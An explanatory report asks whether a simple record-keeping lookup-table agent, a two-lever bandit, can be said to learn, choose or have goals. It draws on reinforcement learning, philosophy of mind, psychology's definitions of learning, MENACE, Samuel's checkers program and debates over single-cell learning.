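# Can a simple lookup-table system learn, choose or have goals?

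## The system and the words in dispute

A lookup table is a list that pairs each possible input with an output. A machine that uses one finds the row for its present input and produces the output listed there. Some very simple machines build such a table from their own past actions. Each time they act, they store their current goal, the action they took and whether it succeeded. When the same goal comes up again, they take the action with the best record of success. In this report, "record-keeping agent" means a machine of this kind.

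People who watch such a machine tend to describe it as they would an animal. They say it learned which lever gives food, chose the left one, and had the goal of getting food. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether any of this is literally true. A few lines of code describe the machine completely, so the disagreement is mainly about what counts as learning, choosing or having a goal.

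The word "agent" in the name does not imply that the system can learn, choose or have goals. In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) apply it to anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors. They even count a clock as a degenerate case.

### Two goals and two levers

Suppose a device has a dial with two settings, food and water, and two levers, L and R. Something outside the device sets the dial. After each press a sensor reports whether the thing on the dial arrived. The device's records look like this:

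| Goal | Lever L | Lever R | Lever it presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 8 successes in 10 tries (0.8) | 2 in 10 (0.2) | L |
| Water | 1 in 10 (0.1) | 6 in 10 (0.6) | R |

The figures in brackets are success rates: successes divided by tries, for one lever under one goal. The whole program runs as follows.

```
repeat:
    g = the current goal
    for each action a:
        rate[a] = successes[g, a] / tries[g, a]    (0 if never tried)
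    a = the action with the highest rate           (ties: first in the list)
    do a, and read whether it succeeded
    add 1 to tries[g, a]
    if it succeeded, add 1 to successes[g, a]
```

With the dial at food, the program compares 0.8 with 0.2 and the device presses L. If food arrives, the record becomes 9 successes in 11 tries and the rate rises to about 0.82. If not, it becomes 8 in 11 and the rate falls to about 0.73. The other three rates don't change. The device stores only eight numbers, four counts of tries and four of successes.

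The rule could not have produced these records by itself. If the records had started empty, the first lever to succeed for food would have kept a rate above zero, and the device would have pressed only that lever for food from then on, because the other's rate would still be zero. So the example needs a training period, in which the device pressed each lever ten times under each goal, whatever the records showed. Some of the credit for what the device "knows" thus goes to whoever arranged the training.

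### What AI researchers would call it

The device belongs to a branch of AI called reinforcement learning. Sutton and Barto, in the second edition of their textbook, define reinforcement learning as learning to map situations to actions so as to maximise a numerical signal, the reward. No teacher tells the learner which action is right, so it has to find out by trial which actions bring reward. For the device, the reward is 1 when the press succeeds and 0 when it fails.

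A policy is the rule, however stored, that gives an action for each situation. Sutton and Barto note that it may be a simple lookup table or involve a long search. The device's present policy has two lines: for food press L, for water press R. This policy depends on the eight numbers and can change when they do. Much of the argument about learning depends on distinguishing the policy from the numbers.

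The device also faces an unusually easy problem. In a bandit problem (named after the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine), a player chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown payoffs, and no action changes the situation that comes next. Sutton and Barto describe a variant, the contextual bandit, in which the player faces several slot machines in random order and the colour of the display shows which machine it is. The player can then learn to pull one arm on red and another on green. Our device fits this description exactly, with the dial in place of the coloured display. This makes it slightly awkward to credit the device with goals, because the program would run just as before if the settings were painted red and green instead of labelled "food" and "water".

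The device always takes the action that currently looks best, which reinforcement learning researchers call greedy selection. The weakness of this method is that it does no exploration, meaning it never tries an action that looks worse to find out how good it is. Sutton and Barto tested greedy selection on 2,000 randomly generated bandit problems with ten actions each. Over 1,000 steps, its reward levelled off at about 1 per step, when the best possible was about 1.55, and it found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of the best action gave low rewards and it never tried that action again. Methods that occasionally picked an action at random eventually did better. In the lever example, if L stopped giving food altogether, the device would press it through 31 straight failures before L's rate fell below 0.2 and the device tried R again.

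Finally, the field distinguishes model-free methods, which learn the worth of actions directly, from model-based methods, which learn what actions lead to and work out their worth from that. The device is model-free. If L dropped a food pellet nine times out of ten during the water trials, the device would store nine failures under "water" and nothing about food. A model-based system would store that L usually brings food, and could use this as soon as the dial turned to food. If a third setting, salt, were added, the device would have no useful records for it. All its rates would be zero, and it would press L only because L comes first in the list.

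### Three things that go by the name of lookup table

Writers call quite different systems "only a lookup table", and the strength of this objection depends on the system.

The simplest kind is a fixed table, an unchanging list that somebody wrote in advance to assign actions to situations. An engineer could write "food: L; water: R" on a card and wire it into the device. This machine's next press would be the same as the record-keeping agent's, but it would keep pressing L for food after the food ran out, until its hardware failed. Russell and Norvig imagine a clockmaker who knows that a clock's owner will fly from California to Australia on a certain date and builds in a six-hour correction for that day. The clock shows the right time, but the intelligence seems to belong to the designer. They call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour, so a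 fixed table has no autonomy by their definition.

The record-keeping agent fills in its table from its own trials. It put "L" next to "food" because of what happened when it tried the levers, not because the programmer wrote that entry. With different levers, it would have recorded something else.

The third is the giant table, an imaginary fixed table far larger than the two-line card. Its rows stand for whole histories of inputs instead of single situations, and it holds a sensible response to every history that could occur. A giant table could copy every press the record-keeping agent makes if it had a row for every possible run of goals and results (over a trillion rows for the twenty-first press alone). One of those rows would contain the 31 failures, with R written beside it. The table's behaviour can therefore improve with experience even though its entries never change, which makes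 it a favourite test case among philosophers.

### Why the words are unclear

"Learn" has a modest sense that fits the device well. *What is learning? (2013)*, a psychology paper, says learning is usually defined as a change in either behaviour or the organism that results from experience, and finds both definitions faulty. It proposes instead that learning is a change in an organism's behaviour that results from regularities in its environment. The device fits this definition except that it isn't an organism. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, Jan De Houwer and Sean Hughes extend the idea to robots, schools of fish and even genes. The same article starts with the picture most people have of learning, a student cramming for an exam. Learning in that sense requires more, because the student comes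 to know something and can state it or use it in other ways. In *Embracing multiple definitions of learning*, Barron, Hebets and colleagues attribute the variety of definitions mainly to the different methods that disciplines use to detect learning, and they consider several of the definitions useful in practice.

In the undemanding sense of "choose", a system chooses when it has several actions open to it and takes one by comparing them. Sutton and Barto use the word this way when they say that all reinforcement learning agents can choose actions. In the demanding sense, a chooser considers what each option would bring about. Russell and Norvig make a similar distinction. A reflex agent follows rules for which a designer has already worked out the right action, while a goal-based agent uses information about the results of its possible actions. The record-keeping agent fits neither description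 well, because no designer worked out that L is right for food and nothing inside the device describes what pressing L does.

"Goal" may be the most troublesome of the three words. *Goals and targets* gives the example of a man who swings a little girl around to make her laugh and breaks a vase. Her laughter and the broken vase are both outcomes, but only her laughter was the goal of his action. A goal in this sense is an outcome to which an action is directed, and it need not be anything in the head. For Russell and Norvig, a goal describes the standard by which others judge the system, and the system need not contain it either. Psychologists who study animal learning require more. The notes on *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes* from the course Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science quote Dickinson (2016), who holds that two separable processes, one goal-directed and one habitual,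 control behaviour such as lever-pressing. Goal-directed control depends on knowing what an action brings about and on what that result is worth now. Under habitual control, a situation triggers a behaviour because that behaviour earned a reward there before. An animal or a device could press a food lever reliably under either kind of control.

The demanding senses of these words usually rely on mental representation, an inner state that stands for something and can be wrong about it. When the food runs out, the device still has 0.8 stored for L. That number might be mistaken, or it might just be an accurate record of past presses. Calling it mistaken requires a standard that it fails to meet. In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama describe how most philosophers in the tradition called teleosemantics find that standard in what a trait evolved to do. They propose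 looking for it instead in the way a living thing maintains itself. The device has neither an evolutionary history nor a body to maintain, though it does have a designer with a purpose.

One word covers so much for a fairly simple reason. The post *When we speak about entities 'wanting' things, or having 'goal-directed behaviour'* points out that most of the actors we deal with closely resemble us and one another, so our concepts combine features that can occur separately. A hungry person heads for food, can picture it, feels the lack of it and will find another way round if the kitchen door is locked. We don't need separate words for these features until we meet something that has the first and lacks the others. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers (1979)* adds that words like "belief" have meaning only within approximate theories, and that demanding a definite answer from them in every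 conceivable state of the world unfairly destroys them. That seems right, and some of the questions about the device may have no factual answer, though it would be lazy to assume so at the start.

### Three families of criteria

People propose three kinds of test for whether these words apply, based on what the system does, how it works inside, or how it came to work that way.

The best-known test of the first family comes from Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which describes the intentional stance. Someone using this strategy treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and desire given its place and purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that a system is a believer in the fullest sense if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour.

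Block defends the purest form of the second family in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He holds that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible circumstance, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all, because they process information differently. He thinks some mechanisms disqualify a system from being intelligent, but that many mechanisms unlike our own do not. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our films, he argues, it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their psychology ran on quite different principles. A critic replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that Block's own example, an unintelligent machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would, fails because of its linguistic behaviour and not because of its internal workings.

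Others examine a system's internal mechanism for more practical reasons. According to *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon (2025)*, a system that models its surroundings is much closer to our usual idea of an agent than one that looks up its actions, because it can make reasoned decisions when the situation or the goal is new. This claim is weaker than Block's, because it values the mechanism for the behaviour it makes possible. Someone could accept it and still hold that only behaviour ultimately matters. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, from the AI alignment literature, looks directly inside the system for an explicit representation of the goal and an explicit process that optimises it.

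Tests in the third family concern a system's history. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill contrasts philosophers such as Millikan and Stout, who explain actions by facts about how things should be or have been in the past, with Davidson and Velleman, who explain them by beliefs and desires. Russell and Norvig's notion of autonomy is somewhat similar, since it depends on whether the behaviour came from experience or from a designer.

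The families can give different answers, as variants of the device show. If L stopped giving food, a device wired to the two-line card and the record-keeping agent would both keep pressing L for 31 failures. The record-keeping agent would then try R, but the other device never would, so a long enough test of behaviour can separate them. A giant table that copies the device press for press differs from it only in its internal mechanism. If an engineer typed the eight numbers into a second, untrained device, the two devices would from then on be identical in both behaviour and mechanism. Only a historical test could distinguish the one that had learned that L gives food from the one that had not.

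Butterfill concludes that the two camps describe different things, and that there are at least two kinds of purposive action. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argue that any measurement of it holds only relative to a frame of reference. The dial shows why someone might think so. If it counts as part of the device, the device contains a setting that reads "food", but if it counts as part of the surroundings, the device merely responds to a signal.

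## Keeping and updating the records: does the system learn?

The device's program stays the same however long it runs. Only the eight numbers change, so if the device learns anything, it does so when it updates them.

Instead of counting successes, the program could store the rate itself and correct it after each press:

`new rate = old rate + (outcome - old rate) / number of tries`

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the number of tries includes the latest press. Suppose the dial is set to food, and pressing L has succeeded in 8 of 10 tries but fails on the eleventh. The outcome is 0.8 below the old rate, and dividing that difference by 11 gives about 0.07. The rate therefore drops from 0.80 to about 0.73, or 8/11, the same rate that counting gave.

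Reinforcement learning researchers call the difference in brackets a prediction error. In the university course notes *Individual learning*, Barfuss (2024) compares a closely related quantity with the activity of dopamine neurons in monkeys. These neurons fire rapidly when a reward arrives unexpectedly and pause when an expected reward fails to come. This kind of arithmetic is evidently not limited to toy systems, though the similarity does not show that the device expects food.

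Barfuss also separates a learner's estimates of what its actions are worth from its rule for acting and its rule for learning. In the device, the estimates are the stored rates, the rule for acting is "take the highest", and the rule for learning is the formula above. The course code also includes a simpler agent whose learning rule is empty, so it is in effect a fixed table of probabilities.

Two properties of the formula cause problems later. First, the order of the outcomes doesn't affect the rate. Eight successes followed by two failures give the same 0.8 as two failures followed by eight successes, though a person watching would expect different results from the next press. Second, the correction shrinks as the record grows. The eleventh press moves the rate an eleventh of the way toward the new outcome, and the hundredth moves it only a hundredth of the way.

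### Getting stuck on the worse lever

Suppose L gives food 80% of the time and R 60%, and the device has tried each lever once. There is a 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 chance that L failed and R succeeded, which leaves L with a recorded rate of 0 and R with a recorded rate of 1. R's recorded rate will then fall towards 0.6 but never reach zero, so the device will never press L again. About one device in eight would therefore keep pressing the worse lever forever because of a single unlucky press.

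More training helps, but after ten tries of each lever, the two records would still be in the wrong order about one time in ten. Most of these mistakes get corrected, because R's stored rate drifts down to 0.6 and L's is often that high or higher, so the device tries L again. In about 2 cases in 100, L's record is both worse than R's and no better than 0.5, and the device may well stay on R for good.

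The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* calls the general problem the explore–exploit dilemma, because an agent that always explores never uses what it has learned. There are several standard ways to balance the two.

The crudest method is to pick a lever at random occasionally. On one press in ten, say, the device ignores its records and chooses randomly. Half of these presses land on L, and L's record soon recovers from its bad start. But the random presses never stop, so even after the records become accurate, one press in twenty still goes to the worse lever, and the device gets about one fewer success per hundred presses.

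Upper confidence bounds direct exploration toward levers the device has tried less often. The device adds a bonus to each lever's success rate and presses the lever with the higher total. In a common version, the bonus is √(2 ln N / n), where N is the number of presses so far under this goal and n is the number of times the device has tried this lever. After the unlucky start, R has the higher total, so the device presses it. But each press of R shrinks R's bonus and slightly raises L's. Even if R succeeded every time, the seventh press would go to L.

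Thompson sampling presses each lever with a probability equal to the chance that it is the better one, given the records. Each record is compatible with a range of true rates, some more probable than others. The device draws one rate at random for each lever, with more probable rates drawn more often, and presses the lever with the higher draw. If every rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the outset, L, with one failure, would win about one draw in six against R, with one success. The original food records, 8 in 10 for L and 2 in 10 for R, leave much less doubt about which lever is better, so R would win only about one draw in 220.

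None of these methods touches the formula for updating. They change which levers the device presses, and therefore what it has records of.

### Unlearning too slowly

If the records for food start at their original values, 0.8 for L and 0.2 for R, and someone then swaps the levers' food supplies, L will work one time in five and R four times in five. This is worse for the device than if L stops working altogether, when it switches after 31 failures. L still succeeds sometimes, so its stored rate sinks towards 0.2 from above, and R's stored rate is exactly 0.2. L's record will fall below R's only after a run of bad luck, and in about half of all cases the switch would take more than 500 presses.

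A simple fix is to change the stored rate by a constant fraction of the gap each time, such as a tenth, instead of dividing the gap by the number of tries. The table gives L's stored rate under both rules if L always fails.

| Failures in a row | Average of all tries | Constant step of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| 14 | 0.33 | 0.18 (switches to R) |
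| 31 | 0.195 (switches to R) | |

The constant step gives old outcomes less and less weight, so the device switches after 14 failures instead of 31. But the stored rate never settles, because one failure lowers it from 0.80 to 0.72 no matter how many presses came before. For a lever that works 80% of the time, the stored rate would typically vary by about 0.09 on either side of the true rate. The right step depends on how often the levers change, which the eight numbers don't record.

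Neither rule helps if the change is in the lever the device isn't pressing. If R began to give food every time while L stayed at 80%, the device would keep pressing L. Without exploration, it can detect a decline in L but not an improvement in R.

### Matchboxes and draughts

People have built machines like this and run into the same troubles. *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes and coloured beads that learns noughts and crosses. Each of its 287 boxes stands for one position that the opening player can meet (Chalkdust's *Menace*, a magazine article, gives 304), and each bead colour stands for a possible move. The operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it, tilts it, and plays the move shown by the first bead to reach the front. After a defeat, the operator removes the bead that was played from every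 box used in the game. After a draw, the operator adds one extra bead of the same colour to each of these boxes, and after a win, three.

The beads serve as the record, and the machine explores without any special rule because a move with few beads still comes up sometimes. But it can still get stuck, because a single defeat can permanently remove a move from a late box. The box for the first move starts with four beads of each colour, while the boxes for the machine's fourth move start with only one of each. Michie gave the late boxes fewer beads so that they would change faster, because a late move is more likely to be responsible for the result.

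Michie also simulated the matchboxes on a Pegasus 2 computer, which played about one game a second. When the simulated learner played first against an opponent that moved at random, it did not reach faultless play in either of two runs. Michie thought the rewards and punishments were too strong, so the machine "jumped to premature conclusions" and never quite got rid of them, which is the same lock-in problem. When both sides learned, they played at near-expert level after a few hundred games. Michie then changed the program to judge each result against a running average of past results, with an adjustable factor that made older games count for less. A draw would now reward a machine that usually lost and punish one that usually won.

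Draughts has far too many positions to give each one a matchbox. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. The program saved the positions that came up in play, together with their scores, which Samuel called rote learning. If a three-move look-ahead later ended at a saved position, the stored score already took account of three further moves, so the program was in effect looking six moves ahead. Each saved position had an age that rose over time and halved whenever the program used the position. The program forgot positions by deleting those that grew too old.

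After many games against itself and against people, and others that it followed from books, the program had about 53,000 positions on tape. It played a very good opening and recognised most won and lost endings many moves in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel rated it a better-than-average novice and estimated that the middle game would need at least 20 times as many positions. The middle game probably lagged because a table helps only with positions that recur. Openings and endings repeat from game to game, but a position from the middle of one game may never occur again.

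### Improvement, behaviour or an inner change

Samuel called this learning, though not a very advanced kind, because the program would improve with time. Tom Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997) turned the idea into a standard definition, under which a program learns from experience if its performance at some class of tasks, by some measure, improves with that experience. The trained device easily meets this definition. If its stored rates are correct and both goals come up equally often, it succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 42.5% for random pressing.

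The device that got stuck is a harder case. Its levers work 80% and 60% of the time, so random pressing would succeed 70% of the time, but the device succeeds only 60% of the time. Experience has made it worse, so by Mitchell's definition it hasn't learned, although it runs the same program as luckier devices. The definition could also be read as applying to programs rather than single runs. Across many such devices, with L first in the list, the press after the two trial presses succeeds 77.6% of the time on average, which is better than the 70% from random pressing. This reading seems fairer, but it makes "it learned" a claim about the design that may be false of a particular device.

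*What is learning?* avoids this difficulty because its definition requires only that regularities in the environment change behaviour, and it says that the change need not be for the better. By this definition, the stuck device has learned to press R, since pressing R brought food and pressing L didn't. One pairing of press and food is enough, because the paper counts several events at a single moment as a regularity, to allow for learning in one trial. This definition fits ordinary speech better than Mitchell's does, since we commonly say that people learn bad habits and superstitions.

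However, a definition based on behaviour has trouble when a stored record changes but behaviour never does. When L stops giving food, the first 30 failures change the device's stored rate but not its behaviour, and the 31st makes it switch to R. *What is learning?* can handle this delay because it allows an experience to change behaviour much later. Its example is a 1930 experiment by Tolman and Honzik in which rats that had explored a maze without food later learned more quickly where the food was. So once the device switches to R, all 31 failures count as causes of the switch. But if someone unplugs it after the 30th, its behaviour has not changed, and it is hard to say what it learned. The paper counts electrical activity in the brain as behaviour, but not an organism's physical makeup, and a stored number seems closer to makeup.

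The rival approach defines learning by what changes inside the learner. *What is learning?* quotes a textbook by Domjan that defines learning as an enduring change in the mechanisms of behaviour. By that standard the device learns from every failure. The paper's main objection is that nobody is sure what changes inside an organism when it learns, or how to detect the change. That is a serious problem with a rat, but anyone can read the device's eight numbers. In the Association for Psychological Science article, De Houwer adds that different systems probably store information by different mechanisms, so a definition based on storage makes them hard to compare. This objection still applies to comparing the device with the rat, but for the device alone, a definition based on internal change is easier to use.

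In *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, Michie (1982) defines learning in machines by internal changes. A program learns when it creates or modifies stored information so that what it can deliver becomes more accurate, greater in amount, or deliverable with less work or in less time. Samuel's stored positions reduced the work needed to produce good scores. The device's rates generally become more accurate with use. Even the stuck device's rate for R becomes more accurate, though its rate for L is badly wrong.

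### Rote learning and new cases

Some people would call all of this memorising and keep the word "learning" for something that carries over to new cases. Samuel also saw the limits of rote learning and tried a second method, which stored no positions. The program scored each position with a formula based on features such as mobility, and as it played, it adjusted the weights of 16 features chosen from a list of 38. A weight learned in one game applies to every position in the next. Samuel reported that a program given the rules, a sense of direction and a rough list of relevant features could outplay its programmer after eight or ten hours of play. A later paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, described a better method of this general kind, but it still could not beat the masters.

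Samuel's program kept the records behind those weights much as the device keeps its own, but with a fix for each of the device's faults. It kept a running average for every feature. It treated a new feature as if it had already been used 16 times and found worthless, so that one early result couldn't swing the average. It also never divided by more than 256 when updating the average, so that recent experience could outweigh old.

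Even a lookup table generalises, because it groups different cases into one row, so the contrast between rote learning and generalisation is less sharp than it seems. In each of these examples, a person decided in advance which differences to ignore. The device treats all food presses as one case, though no two are exactly alike, because its designer gave food a single row. MENACE counts four rotated or reflected versions of a position as one. Samuel's program stored every board as if it were Black's turn to move, which nearly halved the number of boards.

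A similarity measure makes such decisions a matter of degree. In *Beating a Defender in Robotic Soccer*, Stone and Veloso built a record-keeping agent of this sort for a simulated game between model cars. A defender circles in front of the goal, and the agent either shoots or passes to a teammate so that the ball rebounds towards the goal. The agent observes only the defender's position on the circle, an angle such as 72.345 degrees, which will probably never occur again. So the memory has a fixed number of slots spaced evenly round the circle, 18 in one version and 360 in another. Each experience counts towards the two nearest slots according to its distance from each.

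With 18 slots, a pass that scores from 110 degrees adds half a try and half a success to each of the slots at 100 and 120. If a pass from 125 degrees then misses, the slot at 120 gains three quarters of a try and no success, so its success rate for passing is now 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. To act, the agent looks up the slot nearest to the defender and takes the action with the higher success rate, if that rate is above 0.5. Otherwise it acts at random, with a preference for an action it hasn't yet tried there.

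Neither action can score from many starting positions, so even perfect play scored only 73.6% of the time with the defender at its usual speed, compared with 41.3% for random play. Stone and Veloso trained the memory at that speed and then changed the speed. The old records lowered the agent's score over the next 1,000 trials, especially in the version with 360 slots, but over the following 1,000 it came close to the best possible score. They concluded that their memory copes well with change. This was a mild test, though, because the agent had trained on only one shot and one pass at each slot. The agent keeps running totals, as the device does, so records from a long training at the old speed would have taken much longer to outweigh. In another test the defender's speed varied at random. An agent with records from the old speed did better at first than one that started with an empty memory,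 but the second agent later overtook it.

The same trick would give the record-keeping agent something to go on when a new goal appears. Suppose the dial acquires a setting for nuts, and a similarity measure counts nuts as three quarters like food and one quarter like water. L's borrowed record is then 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 1 = 6.25 successes in 10 tries, and R's is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 in 10. The device presses L for nuts on the first occasion, and for a reason. (Case-based decision theory, an account of choice from economics, also weights past cases by similarity.)

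However, this reason is good only if the similarity measure is good. If the two weights are exchanged, so that nuts count as mostly like water, the totals become 2.75 for L and 5 for R, and the same experience leads to the opposite press. In the soccer game, the measure works because a small difference in the defender's position usually makes little difference to a shot, which Stone and Veloso knew when they chose it. A device with a good similarity measure passes the test of new cases, but much of the credit belongs to whoever supplied the measure, unless the device also adjusts the measure based on its results.

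### The dispute over single cells

Biologists have argued since the early twentieth century about whether a single cell can learn, partly over the same definitions. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) went back to the psychologist Beatrice Gelber's 1950s experiments on *Paramecium aurelia*, a one-celled organism that feeds on bacteria. Gelber repeatedly dipped a wire into a culture of paramecia, coating it with bacteria before every third training trial. After the training, more paramecia clung to a clean wire than before. Neither an untrained group nor a group exposed only to the clean wire showed this change.

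Another psychologist, Donald Jensen, objected that the training had left bacteria in the water near the wire and that nothing in the paramecia had changed. Gelber answered that she routinely stirred the culture between trials. Katz and Deterline then replicated her result, but the response disappeared when they stirred vigorously after the last training trial, which they took as support for Jensen. Gershman and colleagues think the stirring may have broken the connection between wire and food, which weakens trained responses in animals as well. James McConnell, an earlier and sympathetic reviewer, remarked that even a well-trained rat might not run its maze if somebody had just shaken it, and thought that these studies alone couldn't settle the question. Gershman and colleagues find Gelber's evidence convincing overall, but they concede that people on both sides seem to have judged it by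 what they already believed.

More experiments could settle where the change took place, but not which changes count as learning. Gershman and colleagues list several definitions. Some neuroscientists identify learning with changes in the strength of synapses, the connections between nerve cells. By this definition neither a paramecium nor the device can learn, because neither has synapses. Others define learning as extracting information from experience and storing it in a memory for later use. The device does this, and a paramecium might do it chemically. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms* argues that reactions inside a cell could in principle do what a neural network does. It also warns that an earlier experiment, which paired vibration with electric shocks, had not ruled out simpler explanations of the cell's behaviour.

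Gershman and colleagues' broadest definition of learning is a persistent and adaptive change in behaviour as a result of experience. *Learning in the Single-Cell Organism Physarum polycephalum* mentions *Tetrahymena*, a relative of *Paramecium* that swims in circles in a tiny drop of water and keeps circling when it is released into a larger space. This looks like a change of behaviour due to a regularity in its surroundings, which is all that *What is learning?* requires. But circling in open water probably does the cell no good, and if so, the change isn't adaptive. The two definitions disagree about the device stuck on the worse lever for the same reason.

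Jensen claimed that the trace of the training was in the water and not in the animal, and a similar objection can be raised about MENACE. Its trace is in the matchboxes, but a human operator has to add and remove the beads. The operator could follow the rules for the beads without knowing how to play noughts and crosses, so it seems most natural to say that the boxes and the operator learned the game together. In Michie's computer version, the program also does the operator's job, so there is no separate operator to credit with part of the learning.

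## Comparing actions and taking the best: does the system choose?

Besides updating the records, the device's program compares the stored rates and takes the action with the highest rate. This is a choice in the undemanding sense. Whether it is a choice in any stronger sense depends on what those rates are.

The AI researcher Gary Drescher distinguishes situation-action machines from choice machines. A situation-action machine goes straight from features of its situation to an action, like the device wired to the two-line card. A choice machine selects an action by the desirability of what would be the case if it took that action. *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (Drescher, 2009) describes an agent in a simulated world with fruit on its right and a cliff on its left. If it moved right it would get the fruit, and if it moved left it would fall. The agent values fruit and dislikes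 falling, so it moves right. In his view, choosing consists of that computation.

The record-keeping agent is hard to classify. It stores only a success rate for each lever under each goal, and nothing about fruit or cliffs. But it doesn't store the rule "food: L" either. It compares the two levers' rates each time before pressing L, and would press R if the rates were reversed. So the classification depends on whether "L has succeeded in 8 of 10 tries" can serve the same function as "if the device pressed L, food would probably come".

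### When the outcome is already determined

Determinism is no reason to treat the device differently from people in a deterministic universe. The dial setting and the eight numbers determine the device's next press, so anybody with a pencil could work it out beforehand. One could object that the device therefore doesn't choose, whatever its records show. Evans (2024) states the general form of this worry: if determinism is true, the outcome of any deliberation is the only outcome available, because the reasoning could not have gone any other way. That applies to people in such a universe as much as to the device.

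Drescher replies that choice is a computation, like adding up a list of numbers. The total is settled before anyone adds them up, but the adding still occurs. In the same way, choice takes place whether or not its result was predictable. It also makes a difference, because an agent that correctly anticipates the results of its actions will achieve more of its goals than a fatalist that sees no point in doing anything. A reader commenting on the transcript of the talk objects that Drescher concedes too much when he calls everything that happens unalterable. A different action would be inconsistent with the laws of nature and the past taken together, but it doesn't follow that the action was impossible in itself. The commenter rightly thinks Drescher's main argument survives this objection.

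The reply answers the objection that a deterministic device can't choose, but it doesn't show that this device does choose, since the two-line card is just as deterministic. Adding random exploration doesn't help, because the random presses don't depend on the records and look less like choices than the other presses do.

### McCarthy's two stages

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, tried to say exactly what kind of computation a choice is. McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, splits it into two stages. The first works out the available actions and their consequences, and the second decides which action is preferable and does it. For two actions, the rule is:

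`Choose(a1, a2, s) = a1 if the actor prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s); otherwise a2`

Here s is the present situation and Result(a1, s) is the situation that action a1 would lead to. In McCarthy's example, "greedy John" can take one action that would leave him with $2 million or another that would leave him with $1 million. He prefers more wealth, so he takes the first action. The first stage treats both futures as possible, and only the second stage determines which will occur. McCarthy traces the sensation of free will to this arrangement, in which a determined process uses an undetermined theory as a tool.

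McCarthy suspects that greedy John is about as simple as a system with free will can be, and he disagrees with Dennett, who held that free will requires complexity. McCarthy judges a system by its internal structure, so the device's simplicity doesn't count against it. The usual program for noughts and crosses considers alternative moves, but a program that made the same moves by looking up each position in a table would have no free will in his sense. He says the same of Ken Thompson's chess programs for endgames with five or fewer pieces, which also use tables. MENACE, the matchbox machine, would also lack free will in this sense, because its boxes hold beads for moves and nothing about the positions those moves lead to.

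The device has a slightly better claim to choosing than MENACE. McCarthy considers a looser version of his rule, in which the actor simply prefers one action to another in a given situation, without reference to results. The device fits this version exactly, because it ranks L above R when the dial is at food. McCarthy doubts the looser rule because he can't see how to represent ordinary preferences between actions except as preferences between their results. But someone defending the device could reply that its ranking already depends on results, since L ranks above R only because pressing L has more often led to success. McCarthy also allows the results in his formula to be approximate and even probabilistic, so "success, with probability 0.8" counts as a result, though a very approximate one.

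McCarthy (2000) was more generous, crediting an ordinary chess program with a little free will because it tries each move on its list, scores it and takes the one with the highest score. He credits a car with none. The device also goes down a list and takes the highest score. But a chess program gets each score by trying the move on the present position, whereas the device's score for L was in memory before the dial turned to food.

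McCarthy wanted his idea to be testable, so he proposed an experiment with apes. An ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off that side of a shelf. The prize bounces off a series of six baffles and ends up with either the ape or a rival. The ape can see the whole apparatus, and the experimenter resets the baffles at random before each trial. With only one baffle, the ape might just learn which way to move the lever for each setting. Six baffles have 64 possible arrangements. If an ape trained on 32 of them could handle the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thinks it would be reasonable to conclude that it was predicting the bounces.

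A record-keeping agent with one row for each arrangement would fail this test. It would have no records for the 32 new arrangements, so the first time it met each one, it would move the lever in whichever direction came first in its list. But if it had trained on all 64, it would do as well as the ape, and we could tell them apart only by examining its insides. McCarthy describes such an examination for frogs. He would give up his "prejudice" that frogs react to flies without considering the consequences if a frog had a brain area that responded to the taste of flies, this area became active for each of two visible flies in turn, and the frog then went for one or the other in a way that consistently depended on taste.

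### When the records mislead

In the original lever example, the success rates are a reasonable guide to what would happen, because the training period gave neither lever an unfair advantage. Records gathered less carefully can make the worse lever look better, even when there are many of them.

Suppose the food comes from a feeder that is sometimes full and sometimes empty, and the device doesn't record which. R is the better lever in both conditions. But whoever ran the training mostly had the device press L when the feeder was full and R when it was empty. After 100 tries of each lever, the results are these:

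| Lever | Feeder full | Feeder empty | All tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 63 in 90 (0.7) | 1 in 10 (0.1) | 64 in 100 (0.64) |
| R | 9 in 10 (0.9) | 27 in 90 (0.3) | 36 in 100 (0.36) |

Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox. The device stores only the last column, so it presses L. If the feeder is full on a random half of occasions from then on, L will bring food 40% of the time, and R would have brought it 60% of the time. L's stored rate will sink towards 0.4, which is still above the 0.36 stored for R, so the device will almost certainly never go back to R.

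Tossing a coin to pick each training press would have prevented this, because the device would then have tried both levers with about the same mix of full and empty feeders. Separate rows for "full" and "empty" would also have prevented it. The arithmetic was correct, but a success rate measures how often food came when the device pressed L, and choosing requires knowing how often food would come if it pressed L now. The two figures can differ when something that affects the food also affects which lever gets tried.

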